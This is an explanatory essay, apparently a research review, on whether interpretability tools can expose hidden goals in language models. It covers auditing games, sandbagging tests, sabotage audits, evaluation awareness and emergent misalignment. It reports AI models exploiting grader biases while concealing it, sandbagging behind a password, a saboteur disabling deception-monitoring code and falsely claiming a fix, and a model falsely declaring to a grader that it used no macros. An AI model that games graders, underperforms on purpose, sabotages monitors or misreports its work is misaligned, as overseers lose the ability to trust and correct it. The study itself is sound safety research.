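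The method matters to alignment researchers because overseers of a system that outperforms people would need to understand concepts they could not have labelled in advance. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* links the method to Collin Burns's argument that techniques for finding concepts without human labels should keep working on such systems. Understanding is easier to check in chess, because researchers can test whether a concept helps the grandmasters find better moves. AlphaZero also had no incentive to hide anything. If a model used an unfamiliar concept to deceive people, its overseers might have no comparable way to check whether they had understood the concept.

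### How Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes and adds

Yudkowsky's question is about language models, and in March 2025 Anthropic published what was then the most detailed account of one. Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of 30 million features to trace which features influenced which others inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, Claude completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with a line ending in "rabbit".

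*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) recounts that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break in a poem, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had wrongly expected Claude to write that line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding one for "green" changed the line's ending when done at the line break, but had no effect elsewhere in the prompt. Across a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

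There is good evidence that the model planned for a target word in these cases, but it may not always plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. They suggested that either their dictionary of features was incomplete or the model sometimes improvises. *Planning or Improvisation?* adds that Lindsey and colleagues did not document how strongly they had amplified the new features, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

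Tests on openly available models have given mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that the models it studied begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the position become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the sound it has to match. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find this kind of improvising in Claude.

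Larger models may prepare their rhymes earlier. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets, at the line break and at the first word after it. If a model prepares its rhyme at the break, a probe there should do better than one at the next word. The probe at the break had no clear advantage in Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it did in the largest model of each family. As with any probe, this doesn't prove that the larger models use the information the way Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

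Choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it is a familiar technique among poets, and AI researchers had written programs that worked backwards from a goal decades before 2006. But a 2006 program could not compose a sensible, natural line ending in "rabbit". The explanation identifies the word the model is aiming for but leaves out most of how the model composes a line that reaches it. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about the route from Berlin.

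The same study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Both steps are familiar from mental arithmetic. More surprisingly, when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The arithmetic would not impress Yudkowsky, but an overseer who relied on Claude's explanation would have been misled about how it worked.

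### Numbers and text position on curves

The circle from modular addition also appears in full-sized language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported that several of them represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out like a spring. The position along the helix tracks a number's size, and the position around it tracks repeating properties such as the last digit. The models add two numbers by combining their helices, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network combined angles.

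Another curve helps Claude 3.5 Haiku decide when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it has to keep track of how many characters they add up to. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that this running count lies along a curve in the model's activations. Attention components rotate this curve against a second curve representing the line width, and the two match up when little room is left. The model can then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

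These findings were new to the people who made them, and probably nobody had predicted the exact geometry. They also exposed a weakness in the usual tools, since a dictionary of separate features cuts a curve into many pieces that look unrelated. But Yudkowsky explicitly excludes coordinates, and a position on a curve is a kind of coordinate. Neuroscientists had known since the 1970s that animals have cells that respond to particular places, and a program in 2006 could already count the characters in a line.

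### A workspace inside Claude

The strongest candidate for the market is the July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's France-to-China experiment. It makes a claim about how a language model organises its thinking as a whole, whereas the earlier results each explain one skill.

The researchers wanted to find activations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

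J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Here h is the activations, and the derivative gives the effect of a small change. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and passing the result through the model's usual output step produces a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps what the activations generally make the model more likely to say.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reports a small replication on an open Google model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of the model's 34, followed by words such as "legs", although the prompt never mentions a spider. Anthropic's researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar question, and the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6.

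These patterns seemed to behave like the contents of a global workspace. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that separate, specialised processes do most of the brain's work unconsciously. In his theory, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and people can report it and reason with it. The researchers selected their patterns only because the model could put them into words. They were surprised that these patterns also took part in reasoning, changed when the model was told what to think about, and served many different tasks.

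An experiment with Spanish text shows the division most clearly. Claude read a Spanish passage and either continued it or named a famous author who wrote in that language. When researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but still continued the passage in good Spanish. So the model appears to write in Spanish automatically and to use a separate process when a task depends on identifying the language.

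Swaps of this kind often fail. In a systematic test of whether one swap could change the answers to many different questions, the model gave the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The brain theory also involves signals circulating in loops and specialised processors competing for access, and according to the paper, a transformer has no clear equivalent of either.

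The workspace fails the 2006 cutoff as an idea about minds, because Baars's theory was well known by then. Since the 1970s, AI researchers had also been building "blackboard" systems, in which separate programs share results by writing to a common memory. The best argument for counting the language-model workspace is that nobody designed it. Stanislas Dehaene, who helped to develop the brain theory, and his fellow neuroscientist Lionel Naccache called the result a landmark for consciousness research, partly because the workspace had emerged through training. Their point makes it an important discovery about language models, but Yudkowsky asks whether the pattern itself was unfamiliar.

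The workspace also fits his example poorly. When researchers suppress its patterns, the model can still speak fluently and mainly loses the ability to do more complex reasoning, so most of what lets Claude talk like a person must happen elsewhere. The workspace has more to do with modern models' ability to reason about almost any subject, which programs in 2006 also lacked. Even for that ability, it explains where intermediate results are available but not how the rest of the network produces them.

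### Is the 2006 cutoff fair?

Yudkowsky admits that the year is arbitrary, and moving it by a few years would change little. A more serious objection is that people can redescribe almost any finding in old terms once they understand it, and if that disqualifies a finding, nobody can win the bet. Everything a neural network does is arithmetic, so a strict enough judge can always break a discovery into familiar parts. Such a judge could dismiss AlphaZero's concepts as unusual combinations of ordinary chess ideas.

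Yudkowsky's emphasis on abilities provides a partial answer. The parts of an explanation can be old as long as the whole explains how to do something that nobody in 2006 knew how to do. One way to check this without arguing over vocabulary is to write an ordinary program from the explanation and see whether it works. The addition circle passes, since a few lines of code reproduce it, but programs could already add in 2006. A program based on the account of rhyming could choose "rabbit" as the last word of a line but would still need a language model to write the line. An explanation of conversation or humour that passed this check would be hard to dismiss as something people already knew.

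Another way to test a redescription is to see whether it predicts something new. "Workspace" may be an old word, but Anthropic's researchers used the idea to predict something they had not yet observed in a language model. They reasoned that if Claude thinks with words it might later say, training it to say different things when interrupted should change how it thinks when uninterrupted. They trained it to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new patterns the training had produced.

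Neither argument addresses the possibility that modern models' abilities come from a vast number of familiar operations, with no single unfamiliar idea behind them. In that case the market would resolve to "no" even if researchers had explained a model completely. The mechanism of Casper's tiny number-pair network, for example, turned out to be understandable and rather dull. A "no" would therefore be weak evidence that interpretability has failed.

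A scientific model could provide a cleaner test of novelty, because a laboratory can check what researchers find inside it. Anthropic's paper gives an example in which Claude's internal patterns indicated a protein's biological function after the model had read only the protein's raw sequence. That example shows Claude recognizing a known function, since someone had to know it already to see that the reading was right. If researchers found a function that no biologist had assigned to a protein, and an experiment confirmed it, the result would be new to science. It still might not satisfy Yudkowsky, because a new fact about proteins could rest on a familiar way of thinking.

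Alignment doesn't necessarily depend on meeting his standard. A model could deceive its developers using ordinary ideas about secrecy and trust, and investigators could recognise these without learning any new cognitive science. But they would need to be able to find something they were not told to look for, in a model someone else had chosen. Casper's challenges tested this ability on toy networks, and researchers have since tested it on a larger scale by planting hidden behaviours in language models.

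## Can interpretability expose a hidden behaviour in a blind test?

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a flaw and hide it, and other teams try to identify the flaw. This is a larger version of Casper's challenges, with a language model instead of a toy network and a concealed aim instead of a rule for labelling data.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It appears to be the exercise that Amodei described the following month. Four teams investigated the same model, and three found its hidden objective.

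### A model that exploited its graders

Developers often train a chat model using a reward model, a second network trained to predict which replies people will rate highly. The chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Reward models make mistakes, so some replies score well even though people wouldn't prefer them. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that deliberately exploited these mistakes.

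They planted this objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These ranged from favouring recipes with chocolate to disfavouring advice to see a doctor (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

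Leaving out five biases made it possible to check whether the model had learned 47 separate habits or a general aim of pleasing reward models. Only the general aim would give it a reason to show the other five, which it had read about. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that it also began to act on biases it had only read about. The model also had a reason for secrecy, because one of the invented biases was that reward models severely punish any reply admitting that flawed training may have affected the model.

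Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read the replies, was the only one that failed.

This is weaker evidence for examining a model's internals than it looks, because the successful teams had access to both the internals and the training data, and the fourth team had neither. The training data contained invented documents describing the biases that the model was exploiting, so an auditor who searched it for "reward model" could have found the Oxford paper without looking at a single activation. We therefore can't tell from the result how much the internals contributed. Marks and colleagues also audited the model with a sparse autoencoder, but they had trained the autoencoder on data that included the invented documents.

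The fourth team could also have succeeded in principle. The model had learned not to reveal its hidden behaviour when writing as an assistant, but it could be made to write as someone else. Marks and colleagues found that 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the biases when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4 per cent did when it continued a description of an assistant with strange habits.

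Neither trick worked on the replicated Llama model after further training against confession, but its internals revealed more. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an ordinary sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. They found a feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all listed biases. The same feature was active on the documents about the Oxford paper, but on ordinary text it responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers already knew the secret when they noticed the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't. An auditor who saw a chemistry feature become active during a film recommendation could easily have dismissed it as noise.

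### From human teams to automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results from an AI agent that can start afresh each time. The agent could question the target model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

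Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a comparison in which the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. This makes the contribution of the interpretability tools harder to judge.

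A sparse autoencoder learns features for things that come up often in its training data. If that data includes many documents about biased reward models, it will probably learn a feature for them, and an auditor who finds the feature has in effect found the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the tool may then be little more than a complicated way of searching the training data. Developers have this data for their own models and are entitled to use it, but a goal that emerged by accident might not come with documents that describe it.

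The 13 and 42 per cent figures also come from a single target model, which the researchers had used while developing the agent. They tried to avoid tailoring the agent to it, but warn that the results may still be unrepresentative.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

A benchmark with many targets gives a better idea of which tools help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One model slightly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. Another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. A third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases.

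The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing. The gentler one trained a model to imitate evasive replies, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. Using every combination produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on every model with every set of tools, or 896 attempts per set. In every case it could chat with the model, and the researchers measured what each additional tool was worth:

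| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the opening words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

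Only the last of these tools involves the model's internals, and it did the most harm. Steering often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which led the auditor to pursue false leads. The best methods needed only the model's inputs and outputs.

Other interpretability tools did better than honesty steering, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the gentler training against confession, the five interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. When the researchers had used demonstrations instead of documents, with the same training against confession, the tools made almost no difference. On the models with the harsher training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This is discouraging for anyone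 worried about deceptive alignment, because the tools stopped helping when the models became better at hiding the behaviour.

Individual cases are more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model. When it used a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. Access to the model's internals helped here, although two of the methods that needed only inputs and outputs each succeeded in 15 of 16.

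A clue from a model's internals also doesn't help if the auditor doesn't know what to do with it. In the model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code but never tested whether the model was writing answers to fit the test cases. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same weakness when the evidence came from conversations, so interpretability alone can't explain it.

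### Games in which some models are harmless

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the auditor is told to identify it. An auditor of a real model must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested this ability with a game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms to hide its abilities.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed, or "sandbagged", on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The auditors had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, they had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50 per cent confident that any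 harmless model was, and support their accusations with legible evidence.

The auditors were right about only one of the five models after spending 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They accused all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors found the contradictory evidence hard to trust.

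The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and could now train the models. They were right about two of the five, which Taylor and colleagues note is still worse than chance. Training a model on a single correctly answered test question was the most useful technique. It restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. After the game, with the answers known, the researchers tried further methods, including sparse autoencoders. Some looked promising, but the researchers found no strong evidence that any would have changed the result.

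In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic team won a similar game without examining any activations. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, examined the results and identified all five models correctly within two hours.

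Bowman had plenty of evidence. In one conversation, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for deception. It disabled the detection functions and reported that it had fixed the problem. The automated agent, working alone, flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries and average scores obscured the worst conversations among thousands of others. Bowman found those conversations by reading the ones with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

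These saboteurs were not trained to hide from an audit, which makes this game much easier than the sandbagging one, but it is still a useful baseline. Reading a model's outputs carefully may be enough when the model misbehaves openly, so researchers need to show that interpretability helps with models that misbehave covertly.

### Translating activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it instead of working out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder means.

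The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of that activation. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and is trained to reconstruct the original activation from it. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the verbalizer has to put as much useful information as possible into its descriptions.

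The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that produced the mean activation regardless of the description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The tools in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8. By this measure, the descriptions miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations.

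This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could invent a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early runs that skipped this step produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. They also checked the finished tools for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

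The descriptions are often wrong about details, though. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims didn't become rarer with more training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred across several tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes.

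The researchers could measure these errors because they had the text. An auditor wants to know what the model is thinking, and nobody has a known answer to check that against. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which overstates what this evidence shows.

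Researchers can partly check a description by editing it and observing the effect on the model's output. In the rhyme about the carrot, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrot to cheese, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with a rhyme that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house". The description therefore captured something that influenced the output, but the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

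Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model that exploited its graders. They had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game, investigate the model, and they varied the agent's tools. This time they trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text, without the invented documents.

With the natural language autoencoder, the agent sometimes found the root cause without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found references to known biases in reward models. The tool also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in either situation. It had features for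 individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

This is the best evidence from an auditing game that a model's internals can reveal a motive without help from the training data. But the researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for biased reward models. A tool trained on a later layer mentioned many of the model's habits but not their common cause. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to try several layers.

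The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier scheme undervalued it. That seems reasonable, but it means the results can't be compared with Anthropic's 2025 figures, as does the use of a different agent. When the agent could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were, a plain search usually found the Oxford paper almost at once, and the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit. The agent did worse when it could search all the data, because it assumed that the problem came from later training and looked there.

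### Behaviour that nobody planted

Anthropic also used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian well before the message mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint of a Russian speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

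The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from faint and misleading cues, so the researchers suspected that some prompts in its training data had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

This case meets two of the requirements for a hard test. The fault arose in ordinary training, and the investigators didn't know its cause. They also confirmed their explanation independently. But anyone could see that the model was answering in the wrong language, so examining its internals explained a failure that was already known. A developer might have reached the same conclusion by searching the training data for English prompts with Russian answers, although the descriptions gave the investigators a reason to look.

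Behavioural tests also provided the first evidence in another case from the same audit, showing that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's results. Researchers asked it to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the model was hiding something. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to its own answer. References to deception appeared only when it misreported the result, which the researchers took as a sign that it had noticed the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features also showed that the model relied on its earlier answer.

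The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released after Opus 4.6, contains more worrying internal evidence. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that run stored instructions). It used one anyway and put a line in its script declaring that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of its activations referred to the declaration as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model wrote none of this reasoning down.

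A careful reader could have caught the false declaration from the script alone. The activations add evidence of intent, since a false declaration could also be a careless mistake. But that evidence depends on the descriptions being accurate, and a tool that invents details could also invent a motive. Anthropic's researchers tested a related idea in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a note in its prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often. So the description of the reward corresponded to something that affected the choice. This behaviour was brittle, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

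### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Audits rely on models behaving as they would in normal use. The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, and readers can count how often this happens in the transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. Across 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability, they took 50 random tokens from each response and obtained a description for each token. They counted the model as aware of a test in a response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to one.

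On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware of being tested. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. For some programming problems, the descriptions included the name of the benchmark the problems came from. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

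Since nobody can observe directly what a model believes, the researchers checked whether the measurements changed when they should. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone puzzling over a laboratory result. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The measurement also rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away.

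The measurements are useful for comparing one evaluation with another, but a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model suspects a test a fifth of the time. On the blackmail scenario, the method found awareness less often than a reader of the transcripts did. The model had stated its suspicion in a small part of a long response, and the randomly chosen tokens tended to fall outside it. Even tokens next to the statement had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

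Recognising the format of a well-known benchmark also falls far short of deceptive alignment, but it becomes a safety problem if the model acts differently as a result. The simplest alternative to reading activations would be to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this might work, but they prefer to read activations because a model answering a later question can reconsider the whole conversation, and a deceptive model could lie. They don't report how the two methods compare.

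*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a later study at Anthropic, did compare internal access with a simpler method. The researchers built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt. If a model gives odd advice, for example, the system might remove a detail from the prompt and check whether the advice changes. The researchers then asked agents to predict the outcomes of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

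This test is demanding because it uses behaviour that nobody planted and an outcome that can be checked. It measures something narrower than an audit does, since a tool could help an investigator think of a hypothesis, as happened with the Russian answers, without improving predictions about the effect of a particular change to a prompt. But if descriptions of a model's thoughts don't help anyone predict what it will do, there is less reason to trust the descriptions that can't be checked.

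### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

A fair objection is that researchers have mostly tested these tools on hidden behaviours that were deliberately trained into a model. Brief training on one behaviour changes a small part of a model's internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite work in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after such training and inferred what the training was about much more accurately than agents that used only prompts. A goal that developed gradually might not leave such a trace.

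Knowing that a model has a secret also helps the auditor a great deal, because the auditor can discount any explanation in which the model is normal. Suppose instead that one model in a hundred had a hidden goal, and that an audit flagged every such model but also one harmless model in ten. Out of a hundred models, it would flag about eleven, and ten of those would be harmless. The game about sandbagging suggests that this is a practical problem, since its auditors accused every harmless model they examined.

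Anthropic replies that without a known answer, researchers can't measure how much their audits miss. Evan Hubinger gave another reason in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, saying the company wanted to be "ahead of the curve" before models had dangerous hidden objectives in practice. Including harmless models, as Taylor and Treutlein's teams did, gives auditors less of a hint, but they still know that somebody has probably tampered with some of the models.

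Taylor and colleagues add that a planted flaw can be harder to find than a natural one. They trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it first. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also detect the auditors' methods and adapt to them.

I don't think anyone can say yet which effect is larger, and AuditBench gives a reason not to guess.

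The auditor found the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, averaged across all its tools. The two groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models to adopt and conceal them. If the training method alone can more than halve the success rate, a score from an auditing game is weak evidence of the chance of catching a goal that arose in some other way.

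Treutlein and colleagues propose a harder game, in which the saboteurs recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. Bowman's method of reading the worst conversations would then be of little use, because there might be no bad conversations to read. Auditors would have to find the intention to misbehave in a model that had not yet misbehaved.

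## Can interpretability warn of a failure before it shows in outputs?

Auditors might get a warning about a model's intentions at three points before it misbehaves. Before training, developers could examine the data for anything likely to change the model's character. During training, they could watch the model's internals while it still passes behavioural tests. Once people are using the model, a monitor could read its activations on each prompt before it replies.

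A warning has to come before the failure and rarely occur when no failure follows, so studies need to count false alarms as well as correct warnings.

### Predicting how training data will change a model

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, and this can change behaviour unrelated to the examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) recounts several cases, including one where training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were in the nineteenth century, and another where training on insecure code made models misbehave on unrelated subjects.

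Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to predict such changes. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery). To build one, researchers supply the name of the trait and a short description. An automated system then writes prompts that bring out the trait in some replies and its opposite in others, and records the activations behind each group. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

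v = average activation (flattering replies) − average activation (frank replies)

The researchers checked the vectors by steering the model with them. Adding the one for sycophancy made the model flatter its user, and adding the one for hallucination made it invent facts.

To predict the effect of a training sample, Anthropic measures how much further its activations lie along the vector than those of the model's own reply to the same prompt. Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and flattering replies averaged (5, 2) while frank ones averaged (1, 2). The vector would be the difference, (4, 0), so only the first number would matter. If a training reply had activations (4, 7) and the model's own reply had (2, 7), the training reply would lie 2 units further towards flattery. Anthropic calls this the projection difference. A large one suggests that training on the sample will make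 the model more sycophantic.

Anthropic tried this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers had designed some of the training sets to induce unwanted traits. One contained wrong answers to maths questions, and a model trained on it invented facts and showed signs of malice and sycophancy. The scores predicted well which sets would induce which traits.

The researchers then trained models on samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. They compared the samples that scored highest for a trait, those that scored lowest, and a random selection. Models trained on the high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random ones, and models trained on the low-scoring samples usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed every sample that openly displayed the trait. Some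 of the remaining samples looked harmless. For example, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions taught the model to make things up.

This is a forecast because the researchers scored the data before training on it. But they compared the extremes of a huge collection, which is easier than judging one ordinary dataset. They also had to name the trait in advance, and someone preparing a list of bird names would have had no reason to build a vector for living in the nineteenth century.

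*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) presents a method intended to work without a list of traits. The method uses preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. It looks for concepts in the model's internals that separate the better replies from the worse ones, and developers then decide which of these concepts the model should be allowed to learn. In existing datasets, the method found concepts that developers would not want a model to learn.

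Reading the data is the obvious alternative. Ye and colleagues built an automated search that found 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but have side effects a reader would not expect. They gave machine-learning researchers a sample of 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each would induce. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model given the same datasets was right 86 per cent of the time.

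A persona vector therefore has to do better than a language model that reads the training data without access to the internals of the model being trained. Anthropic's results don't settle whether it does, because Anthropic's filter looked for samples that displayed a trait and didn't predict what training on them would do. Ye and colleagues' collection of datasets could be used for a direct comparison. However, they rated a dataset as more surprising when language models failed to predict its effect, so a comparison on the most surprising datasets would be unfair to the language model.

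### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from narrow bad training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o on 6,000 questions about a single subject, paired with incorrect answers. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

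To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour. The strongest was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

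This may explain why training GPT-4o on bad advice about cars could lead it to recommend bank robbery. The model had probably learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Malicious characters are more likely to give harmful advice, so training on such advice makes the model more likely to imitate them in other ways too.

Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, trained a model on each mixture, and compared the feature with their behavioural test:

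| Subject of the bad examples | Share of bad data at which the toxic persona feature rose | Share at which the behavioural test registered misalignment |
|---|---|---|
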